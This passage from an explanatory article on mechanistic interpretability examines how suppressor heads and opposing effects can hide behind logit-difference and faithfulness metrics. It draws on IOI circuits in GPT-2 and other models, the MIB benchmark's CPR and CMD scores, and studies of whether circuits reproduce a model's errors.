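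Both versions can hide a component's support for the strongest wrong option. Suppose the right option, A, has a logit of 5, B has 4, and C and D have 1 each. A component raises B by 2, lowers C and D by 2, and leaves A alone. The average of the four logits falls by 0.5, so the component scores +0.5 and looks supportive. But B now leads A by 6 to 5, and A's share of the probability among the four options has dropped from 0.71 to 0.27. Reporting the difference between A and each wrong option would reveal the problem. Poonia and Jain partly guard against it by also recording whether each patch makes the right option the highest-scoring one.

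Poonia and Jain found eight heads with strongly positive effects and four with strongly negative ones in the 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The selection of questions makes the positive effects less surprising. For every pair of personas, the test kept only questions that the first persona answered correctly and the second got wrong, so transferring all of the first persona's activations would necessarily correct every answer. For the same reason, an improvement after patching in a neutral persona's activations doesn't support their interpretation that racial personas generally harm the model's reasoning. Questions that only the racial persona answered correctly would provide the missing comparison.

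### Why researchers still prefer logit difference

Heimersheim and Nanda acknowledge that logit difference can improve when the model is damaged, but they still trust it most when metrics disagree. Their first reason is that it lets researchers choose which effects to ignore. The head that lowers both names' logits by 2 gets a score of zero because it affects whether the model outputs a name, not which name it outputs. Someone studying how GPT-2 tells Mary from John would want to exclude that head, along with any head that promotes every name.

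Logit difference also suits the transformer's nearly linear readout. A head that adds 1 to the logit difference in favour of Mary gets the same score whether Mary was already far ahead or far behind, while its effect on the probability of Mary depends on the other components' outputs. Logit difference can also detect small contributions that don't change the top answer, which accuracy and rank would miss.

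Zhang and Nanda's results on suppressors support their preference for logit difference. It was the only one of their three metrics to detect both Negative Name Movers under both noise and replacement, whichever names they corrupted. But these results cover only two heads on one task, and the greater-than result for head 10.7 is evidence against that preference.

The case for logit difference is weaker when a prompt has no obvious wrong answer. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (*AtP*, 2024) point out that logit difference depends on the chosen wrong token, which may mean little if several continuations are plausible, and they mainly use log-probability. Multi-token answers raise a similar problem. *Beyond Patching* (2026) scores country names by their first token, as earlier work did, but this metric can't distinguish the United States from the United Kingdom if both begin with the token "United".

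Heimersheim and Nanda recommend recording several metrics, rather than logit difference alone, and looking into any disagreement, because computing another metric takes almost no extra computation once the model has run. For a claim of inhibition, the most useful additions are the log-probabilities of the individual answers.

### Opposite effects on different prompts

A head that helps on half the prompts and hurts equally on the other half has an average effect of zero under any metric.

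Kramár and colleagues measure this with a cancellation ratio:

1 − |sum of the effects| ÷ sum of the effects' absolute values

The ratio is 0 if every effect has the same sign and 1 if the positive and negative effects cancel completely. For effects of +2, −1, +2 and −1, it is 1 − 2/6, or 0.67. They found frequent cancellation on the IOI task in Pythia models of several sizes. They therefore take the absolute value of the effect on each prompt before averaging when they estimate a component's importance.

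Averaging absolute effects keeps positive and negative effects from cancelling, but it also removes the sign. Reporting the ordinary average as well lets readers separate help from harm. In the example, the ordinary average is 0.5 and the average absolute effect is 1.5. Half their sum, 1.0, is the average amount of help per prompt, and half their difference, 0.5, is the average amount of harm. Random variation also produces effects of both signs, so a high cancellation ratio doesn't by itself show that a head has two roles. The next step is to find out whether the sign depends on some property of the prompts.

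The circuit found for a task can depend on the wording of the prompt. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that tested subject-verb agreement in several sentence templates. In GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within a group but hardly at all between groups. They conclude that averaging over templates is a poor way to find the circuit for a task.

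Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, found a similar division on the IOI task. In GPT-2, the circuit depended heavily on the order of the names, while in Pythia-160M it depended on smaller changes of wording. Their method traces one prompt at a time by finding the earlier outputs that cause a head to attend to a particular word. It removes the most influential of these until the attention drops below a threshold. This avoids averaging and corrupted prompts, but it still uses a baseline, since removing a contribution compares it with zero. The method also searches for contributions that raise attention, so it is poorly suited to finding ones that inhibit it.

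Neither study shows how often a head's sign changes between templates. Wu and colleagues ranked connections by the absolute size of their scores, so their ranking ignores sign. Circuits with different connections can also work the same way. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, using words of different frequencies. The circuits contained different connections but were largely interchangeable, and in every model above 70 million parameters, a shared core recovered at least 99% of their performance.

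These results are still a good reason to report the signed effect separately for each template and each order of names, for example +1 for a head when Mary comes first and −1 when John does.

### Opposite effects at different positions

Effects can also cancel within a single prompt. A head produces an output at every token. Its output at the second "John" might raise Mary's lead by 3 while its output at the last word lowers it by 2. Adding these gives +1, which hides the suppression at the last word.

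Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, measured how much this changes the results for GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They used a gradient approximation to score every connection between components at every position, then ranked the connections in two ways. One ranking summed the absolute scores, so positive and negative scores could not cancel. The other summed each prompt's signed scores across positions, then took the absolute value of that total.

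The two lists of the top 1% of connections differed by 17.1%. Lists made by the same method from different subsets of the data differed by 3.9%, so sampling explains little of the difference. For the top 10%, the figures were 12.1% and 2.3%. These figures show that cancellation changes which connections look important, but they don't measure how many totals have a misleading sign.

They fix this by scoring each position separately, which is easy when every prompt has the same number of tokens. For other datasets, they label stretches of text by their role, so that "war" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. They still add scores together within a stretch, then average the totals over prompts without removing their signs. Positive and negative scores therefore no longer cancel between roles, but they can still cancel within a role or between prompts.

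Scoring by position also makes a claim about inhibition more specific. If a head lowers Mary's lead through its output at the last word, where the model makes its prediction, it may be acting directly on the logit for Mary. Its output at an earlier word can affect the prediction only through later heads.

### Opposite effects along different paths

Self-repair can hide a suppressor as well as a supporter. If a head directly lowers Mary's lead by 1 and later layers raise it by 0.9 in response, the head's total effect is only −0.1.

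Attribution patching, which estimates the effect of each patch instead of running it, can get the sign of such a small total wrong. Overestimating the indirect effect by 20% would give +1.08 instead of +0.9, changing the total from −0.1 to +0.08. Kramár and colleagues identify this near-cancellation between direct and indirect effects as one of two main reasons why attribution patching misses important components.

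To find the missed components, they block the gradient through one later layer at a time and recalculate the scores. If a component's direct effect cancels an indirect effect through that layer, blocking the gradient there reveals the component. They tested this on the neurons of Pythia-12B, using a prompt whose answer was Barcelona's country. Of the three worst misses that the method corrected, two were neurons with direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects. The median ratio among neurons with any direct effect was 0.77.

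A ratio of 5.35 means the indirect effect opposed the direct one and was either 81% or 119% of its size. The total effect has the same sign as the direct effect in the first case and the opposite sign in the second. We can't tell which case applies from the published ratio, because it uses absolute values. The third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between different indirect paths.

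Blocking gradients is a good way to find candidates, but it doesn't show their signs because it averages absolute values. To find the signs, a researcher has to measure the direct and total effects separately and report both as signed values. Poonia and Jain isolate a component's direct effect by replacing its corrupted output with its clean output just before the final normalisation, where the change can't affect any later layer. Subtracting this from the total effect gives the indirect effect. When they did this for MLP layers, only those near the end of the network had any direct effect, so the large effects of the first few layers came entirely through later components.

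If several indirect paths oppose one another, even this split isn't enough. Path patching can then measure the effect through each later component separately. For example, it would show whether a head lowers Mary's lead by weakening a Name Mover or by strengthening a Negative Name Mover.

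## Circuit benchmarks: when suppressors and supporters cancel

Supporters and suppressors can also cancel inside a circuit, which makes its faithfulness (the share of performance left after ablating everything else) hard to interpret. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the paper that introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, calculate it as

faithfulness = (circuit − empty circuit) ÷ (full model − empty circuit)

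Each term is a logit difference, and the empty circuit is the model with every component ablated. Ablating a component means patching in its activations from a corrupted prompt, so the choice of prompt sets the score that counts as 0% faithfulness. Suppose the full model scores 3.5 and some circuit scores 0, favoring neither Mary nor John. If the corrupted prompt contains unrelated names, the empty circuit also scores about 0, and the circuit's faithfulness is about 0%. If the corrupted prompt swaps the names, the empty circuit scores −3.5, and the same circuit's faithfulness is 50%.

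### How a circuit scores 100% or more

Suppose a model has ten components whose contributions to Mary's lead simply add up. Eight supporters contribute +1 each, two suppressors contribute −2 each, and the empty circuit scores 0. The full model then scores 8 − 4 = 4. (This example is original.)

| Circuit | Logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| All ten components | 4 | 100% |
| Four supporters | 4 | 100% |
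| Six supporters | 6 | 150% |
| All eight supporters | 8 | 200% |
| Four supporters and both suppressors | 0 | 0% |

A circuit of four supporters matches the full model exactly, although it leaves out the other four supporters and both suppressors. Adding the two suppressors lowers the score to zero, even though they are part of the mechanism.

Researchers often look for the smallest circuit above some minimum score. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) aimed for circuits that recover at least 85% of performance with 1% to 2% of GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections. Leaving out suppressors makes such a target easier to reach, and a minimum doesn't rule out scores that are too high.

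### One score for performance and one for resemblance

Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers had been using faithfulness for two purposes. Some wanted the components that improve performance, and others wanted every component that affects it, for better or worse. The benchmark has a separate score for each:

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

Here f is faithfulness and C_k is the circuit that keeps a fraction k of the model's connections. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the average faithfulness over all circuit sizes, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the average distance of faithfulness from 100%, whether above or below, and zero is best. In practice, Mueller and colleagues test ten sizes from 0.1% to 100% and join the results with straight lines.

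A circuit-finding method scores every connection, and the benchmark builds circuits from the highest-ranked ones. It ranks connections by signed score for CPR, which puts suppressors last, and by absolute score for CMD, which puts strong suppressors early. CPR and CMD are therefore computed on different circuits built from the same scores.

Comparing them gives a rough idea of how much suppression a method has found. The table shows results for EAP-IG, a method from Hanna and colleagues that estimates each connection's patching effect from gradients at several points between the corrupted and clean inputs. The last column follows from CMD, because average faithfulness can't be further from 1 than the average distance of faithfulness from 1.

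| Model and task | Average faithfulness, signed ranking (CPR) | CMD | Average faithfulness, absolute ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 1.85 | 0.03 | 0.97 to 1.03 |
| Gemma-2-2B, IOI | 3.20 | 0.04 | 0.96 to 1.04 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 2.08 | 0.01 | 0.99 to 1.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.00 | about 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, hard science questions | 0.98 | 0.22 | 0.78 to 1.22 |

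On the IOI task in Gemma, signed ranking produces circuits that average more than three times the full model's performance, while absolute ranking produces circuits that nearly match it. This is most likely because the signed circuits leave out connections that suppress the answer. If so, the model's ordinary logit difference is what remains after large opposing effects mostly cancel. There is no such gap on the arithmetic task, so either the model contains little suppression there or EAP-IG fails to find it.

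Both scores depend mainly on large circuits. Circuits with 50% to 100% of the connections get half the weight in the area under the curve, while those with less than 10% get only a tenth. This explains why random circuits get a CPR of 0.25 on GPT-2's IOI task. Even if they recover nothing at any size up to 50%, the area under the straight line from there to the full model is 0.25. A high CPR is therefore better evidence that a method can sort helpful connections from harmful ones than that it can find a small circuit.

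### Does CMD penalise correct answers?

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, object that CMD penalises methods for correctly detecting suppressors. A method that gives suppressors large negative scores adds them to the circuit early, which lowers faithfulness and raises CMD.

The ten-component example shows that this can happen. Ranked by absolute score, the two suppressors come first, so the two-component circuit has a faithfulness of −100%. The table compares three methods, using plain averages over the ten circuit sizes:

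| How the method scores the components | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|
| Every score correct | 1.15 | 1.05 |
| Supporters correct, suppressors scored 0 | 1.15 | 0.45 |
| Every size correct, every sign reversed | −0.05 | 1.05 |

The method that fails to notice the suppressors gets a better CMD than the one that scores everything correctly. CMD also gives the same result whether all the signs are right or all are wrong. CPR catches the reversed signs, but it doesn't separate the first two methods, because both put the suppressors last. (It would separate them if the model also had irrelevant components, which a correct method would rank above the suppressors.)

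The objection is correct about the outcome, but the problem is the ranking rule rather than the distance CMD measures. A circuit made of two suppressors behaves nothing like the full model, so a measure of resemblance should give it a poor score. A method with correct signs could avoid the penalty by adding suppressors together with enough supporters to balance them, which the benchmark allows because entrants can submit finished circuits instead of scores. The low CMD values for IOI also suggest that the penalty is small on that task, even though GPT-2's IOI circuit contains strong suppressors.

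Edin and colleagues' own method, GIM, averages 2.13 on CPR, the metric they prefer, against 1.56 for the best version of EAP-IG. The two perform about equally on CMD. GIM changes how gradients pass through the network to account for self-repair. For example, if a head divides its attention equally between two words that carry the same information, lowering one attention score shifts attention to the other word, so each score looks unimportant by itself. GIM approximates the effect of lowering both.

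Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM leads on CPR because it is better at telling negative effects from positive ones. That is plausible, but ranking the supporters more accurately could also raise CPR. Comparing the signs of GIM's estimates with those of exact patching effects would help settle this.

### Signed or absolute ranking

Hanna and colleagues ranked connections by absolute score, although they expected signed ranking to give better-performing circuits. They did so because signed ranking discards components that matter because they hurt performance. They wanted circuits to be complete as well as faithful, which means containing every important component, including those that inhibit the answer.

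Ranking connections by absolute score doesn't guarantee that a circuit will include suppressors, because the method may give them scores too close to zero. In one of Hanna and colleagues' tasks, GPT-2 small has to name the category a word belongs to, as in "diamonds, and other" followed by "gems". A version of EAP-IG that scores connections by KL divergence found a fully faithful circuit with 2,000 connections, while circuits built from exact patching effects performed worse. Hanna and colleagues warn that the better-performing circuit may have missed important heads with negative effects.

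Some methods don't produce signed scores. Uniform gradient sampling, which Li and Janson introduced with optimal ablation, learns the probability that each connection belongs in the circuit. A probability can't be negative, so signed and absolute ranking give the same order. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, this method matches EAP-IG's CMD of 0.03, but its CPR is 0.97, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG. It finds circuits that resemble the model but doesn't indicate which parts suppress the answer.

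Signed ranking is suited to finding which components promote the right answer, while absolute ranking is suited to explaining how the model arrives at its actual output. Neither CPR nor CMD directly tests whether the connections with negative scores are suppressive. A simple test would be to ablate only those connections, as a group, and see whether the logit difference rises.

### Signs that change between samples

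Ranking by sign assumes that the signs are stable. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues tested this in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), an entry in a competition based on the benchmark. They computed EAP-IG scores on ten samples of prompts from the same task. Scores were positive on some samples and negative on others for 9.1% of connections in GPT-2 small on IOI, and for 6.5% in Qwen-2.5-0.5B on multiple-choice questions about colours.

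These percentages count a connection if its sign changes even once, so they would probably rise with more samples. They also weight all connections equally, excluding only those with an average score of almost exactly zero. Many of the unstable connections may have effects too small to matter. Reporting their share of the total absolute score would show how serious the problem is.

Nikankin and colleagues used the finding to filter connections. They drew ten random samples of the training prompts with replacement, computed each connection's average score and a confidence interval, and kept only connections whose interval lay entirely on one side of a threshold.

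The filter is more lenient than its 95% confidence level suggests. The spread of scores across resampled datasets already estimates the uncertainty of the average, but the formula divides this spread by the square root of ten. With a threshold of zero, a connection passes if its average is more than 0.62 standard deviations from zero. If the scores follow a normal distribution, such a connection can still have the opposite sign in about 27% of resamples. (This calculation is original.)

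They also tried to limit how much of a small circuit suppressors take up. Their positive-negative ratio reserves a minimum share of the circuit for the connections with the highest positive scores, then fills the rest by absolute score. In the ten-component example, choosing five components by absolute score includes both suppressors, and the circuit scores −25%. Reserving 80% of the places for supporters leaves room for only one suppressor and raises the score to 50%. The best ratio differs between models and tasks, so they tuned it separately for each.

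The filter had opposite effects on the two benchmark scores. Used alone on the validation data, it improved CPR in all six combinations of model and task but worsened CMD in four:

| Model and task | CPR without and with the filter | CMD without and with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 2.93, 3.19 | 0.04, 0.10 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, IOI | 2.26, 2.62 | 0.03, 0.28 |
| Gemma-2-2B, IOI | 5.44, 5.61 | 0.06, 0.04 |
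| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, multiple choice | 1.24, 1.25 | 0.14, 0.33 |
| Gemma-2-2B, multiple choice | 1.82, 1.91 | 0.12, 0.09 |
| Gemma-2-2B, easy science questions | 1.92, 1.98 | 0.04, 0.05 |

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), the organisers' report, suggests that removing inconsistent components may make the circuit behave more like the full model. The table is evidence against that explanation for most of the settings tested. A connection that helps on some prompts and hurts on others is still part of how the model works, so removing it can make the circuit behave less like the full model.

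The full entry combined the filter, the ratio and a more exact way of choosing connected circuits. Arad and colleagues report strong CMD results for it on the hidden test data, but most of its differences from EAP-IG were about 0.01. On multiple-choice questions with Llama, its CMD was 0.45, much worse than EAP-IG's 0.14. Nikankin and colleagues found that maximising the total score of a circuit's connections improved faithfulness only modestly, which suggests that the individual scores are poor estimates of importance.

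### Ablating 26 heads does more than ablating all 144

Even exact scores for individual components may not predict what a circuit does, because components interact when researchers ablate them together. Vaidvanathan and colleagues showed this on the IOI task by noising groups of heads with activations from prompts containing three different names. Ablating all 144 heads of GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference by 3.68, while ablating only the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit lowered it by 4.75. The 26-head ablation lowered it more on 860 of 1,000 prompt pairs, so a few extreme prompts can't explain the result.

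The table shows the change in logit difference for each combination:

| | Circuit intact | Circuit ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Other 118 heads intact | 0 | −4.75 |
| Other 118 heads ablated | −1.44 | −3.68 |

Ablating the other heads lowers Mary's lead by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, so as a group they support the right answer. If the circuit has been ablated first, ablating them raises her lead by 1.08 (allowing for rounding), so they suppress the right answer. The two cases use the same reference activations, prompts and metric, and differ only in whether the circuit is intact.

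The difference between these two effects, −1.08 − 1.44 = −2.52, is the cross-interaction. It resembles the interaction term for a single component, except that here both groups are ablated within the clean run. If the two groups' effects were additive, ablating all the heads would lower the logit difference by 4.75 + 1.44 = 6.19.

The intact model's logit difference on IOI is about 3.6. Ablating every head leaves almost no preference between the names, but ablating only the circuit leaves a clear preference for John. Vaidvanathan and colleagues don't identify which of the other heads cause this. Some of them may promote repeated words, such as John, which appears twice in the prompt, and the circuit may normally override them.

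Faithfulness scores show the same conflict. If we treat the heads as the only components, the circuit alone scores (3.68 − 1.44) ÷ 3.68, or 61%, and the other 118 heads alone score −29%. The two scores would sum to 100% if the effects were purely additive, but they sum to 32%. The other heads therefore appear suppressive when judged by what they do alone, but supportive when judged by what the intact model loses without them.

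Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the effect of noising a set of components equals the sum of their individual noising effects plus a cross-interaction for every subset of two or more. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million such subsets, too many to measure, but measuring a few pairs can still be useful. For example, ablating the S-Inhibition head 8.6 halves the noising effects of both Negative Name Movers, to −0.62 for head 10.7 and −0.41 for head 11.10. Testing a circuit that includes both suppressors but leaves out head 8.6 could therefore greatly understate how much they suppress.

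### Circuits and the model's mistakes

Average faithfulness can also hide disagreement on individual prompts. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, published in September, tested whether circuits reproduce the model's wrong answers as well as its right ones. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 IOI prompts. The table shows how often four circuits chose the same name as the model under mean ablation:

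| Circuit | Faithfulness | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' 26 heads | 96% | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 117% | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 99% | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 149% | 98.3% | 11.4% |

ACDC tests connections one at a time and removes those that barely affect the output, while Edge Pruning learns which connections to remove. All three automated circuits were optimized to match the model's whole output distribution rather than to give correct answers. The test allows only two answers, so when a circuit fails to reproduce one of the model's errors, it picks the right name and does better than the model on that prompt.

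Missing suppressors would produce this pattern. If supporters raise Mary's lead by 3 on some prompt and suppressors lower it by 3.5, the model answers "John". A circuit without the suppressors answers "Mary", and its higher logit difference raises its average faithfulness. The two circuits with faithfulness above 100% do miss about 88% of the model's errors.

However, the test doesn't show that missing suppressors are the cause. Wang and colleagues' circuit includes the two Negative Name Movers and has a faithfulness slightly below 100%, yet it misses 85% of the errors. Comparing otherwise identical circuits with and without their suppressors would test the explanation directly.

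Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a correct answer on which the model had a similar margin between the two names. Wang and colleagues' circuit agreed with the model on 94.9% of these matched correct answers but only 14.8% of the errors, so the errors are not simply close calls that any small disturbance would change.

A good CMD doesn't rule out the problem either. Zhang and colleagues' circuits for Gemma-2-2B on hard science questions had a CMD of 0.05. Yet the circuit with 1% of connections reproduced 80.3% of the model's right answers but only 54.4% of its wrong ones. The CMD may have been good despite this gap partly because it gives so little weight to small circuits.

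Zhang and colleagues looked for what Wang and colleagues' circuit was missing by searching for head outputs to restore at particular word positions. They added 63 and tested the expanded circuit on 26,000 new prompts. The circuit's agreement with the model rose from 14.2% to 75.1% on the model's 225 errors and fell only from 99.3% to 98.9% on its correct answers. Random additions with a similar structure raised agreement on errors to 41.3% at most. Shifting the output towards the repeated name raised it to 20.4%, with the same drop in agreement on correct answers.

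On the errors they recover, the restored outputs jointly suppress the right answer relative to their mean values. This doesn't make them suppressors in general, because the model gets all these prompts wrong, and the same outputs may help on other prompts.

Some of the restored outputs work by changing the behavior of heads already in the circuit. Many carry information about the object being given. Replacing that information with the equivalent for "snack" corrected 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. Holding the S-Inhibition heads' outputs fixed eliminated 68 of those corrections, so much of the effect passes through these heads.

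Another group consists of five first-layer heads whose outputs at Mary's name change how later heads attend to it. As a result, the Name Movers copy the name less and a Negative Name Mover suppresses it more. Inserting only the altered signals that determine attention to her name made the original circuit reproduce 35 of the 137 errors. The original circuit already contained the Negative Name Movers, but without these inputs they did not suppress her name strongly enough to reproduce the model's mistakes.
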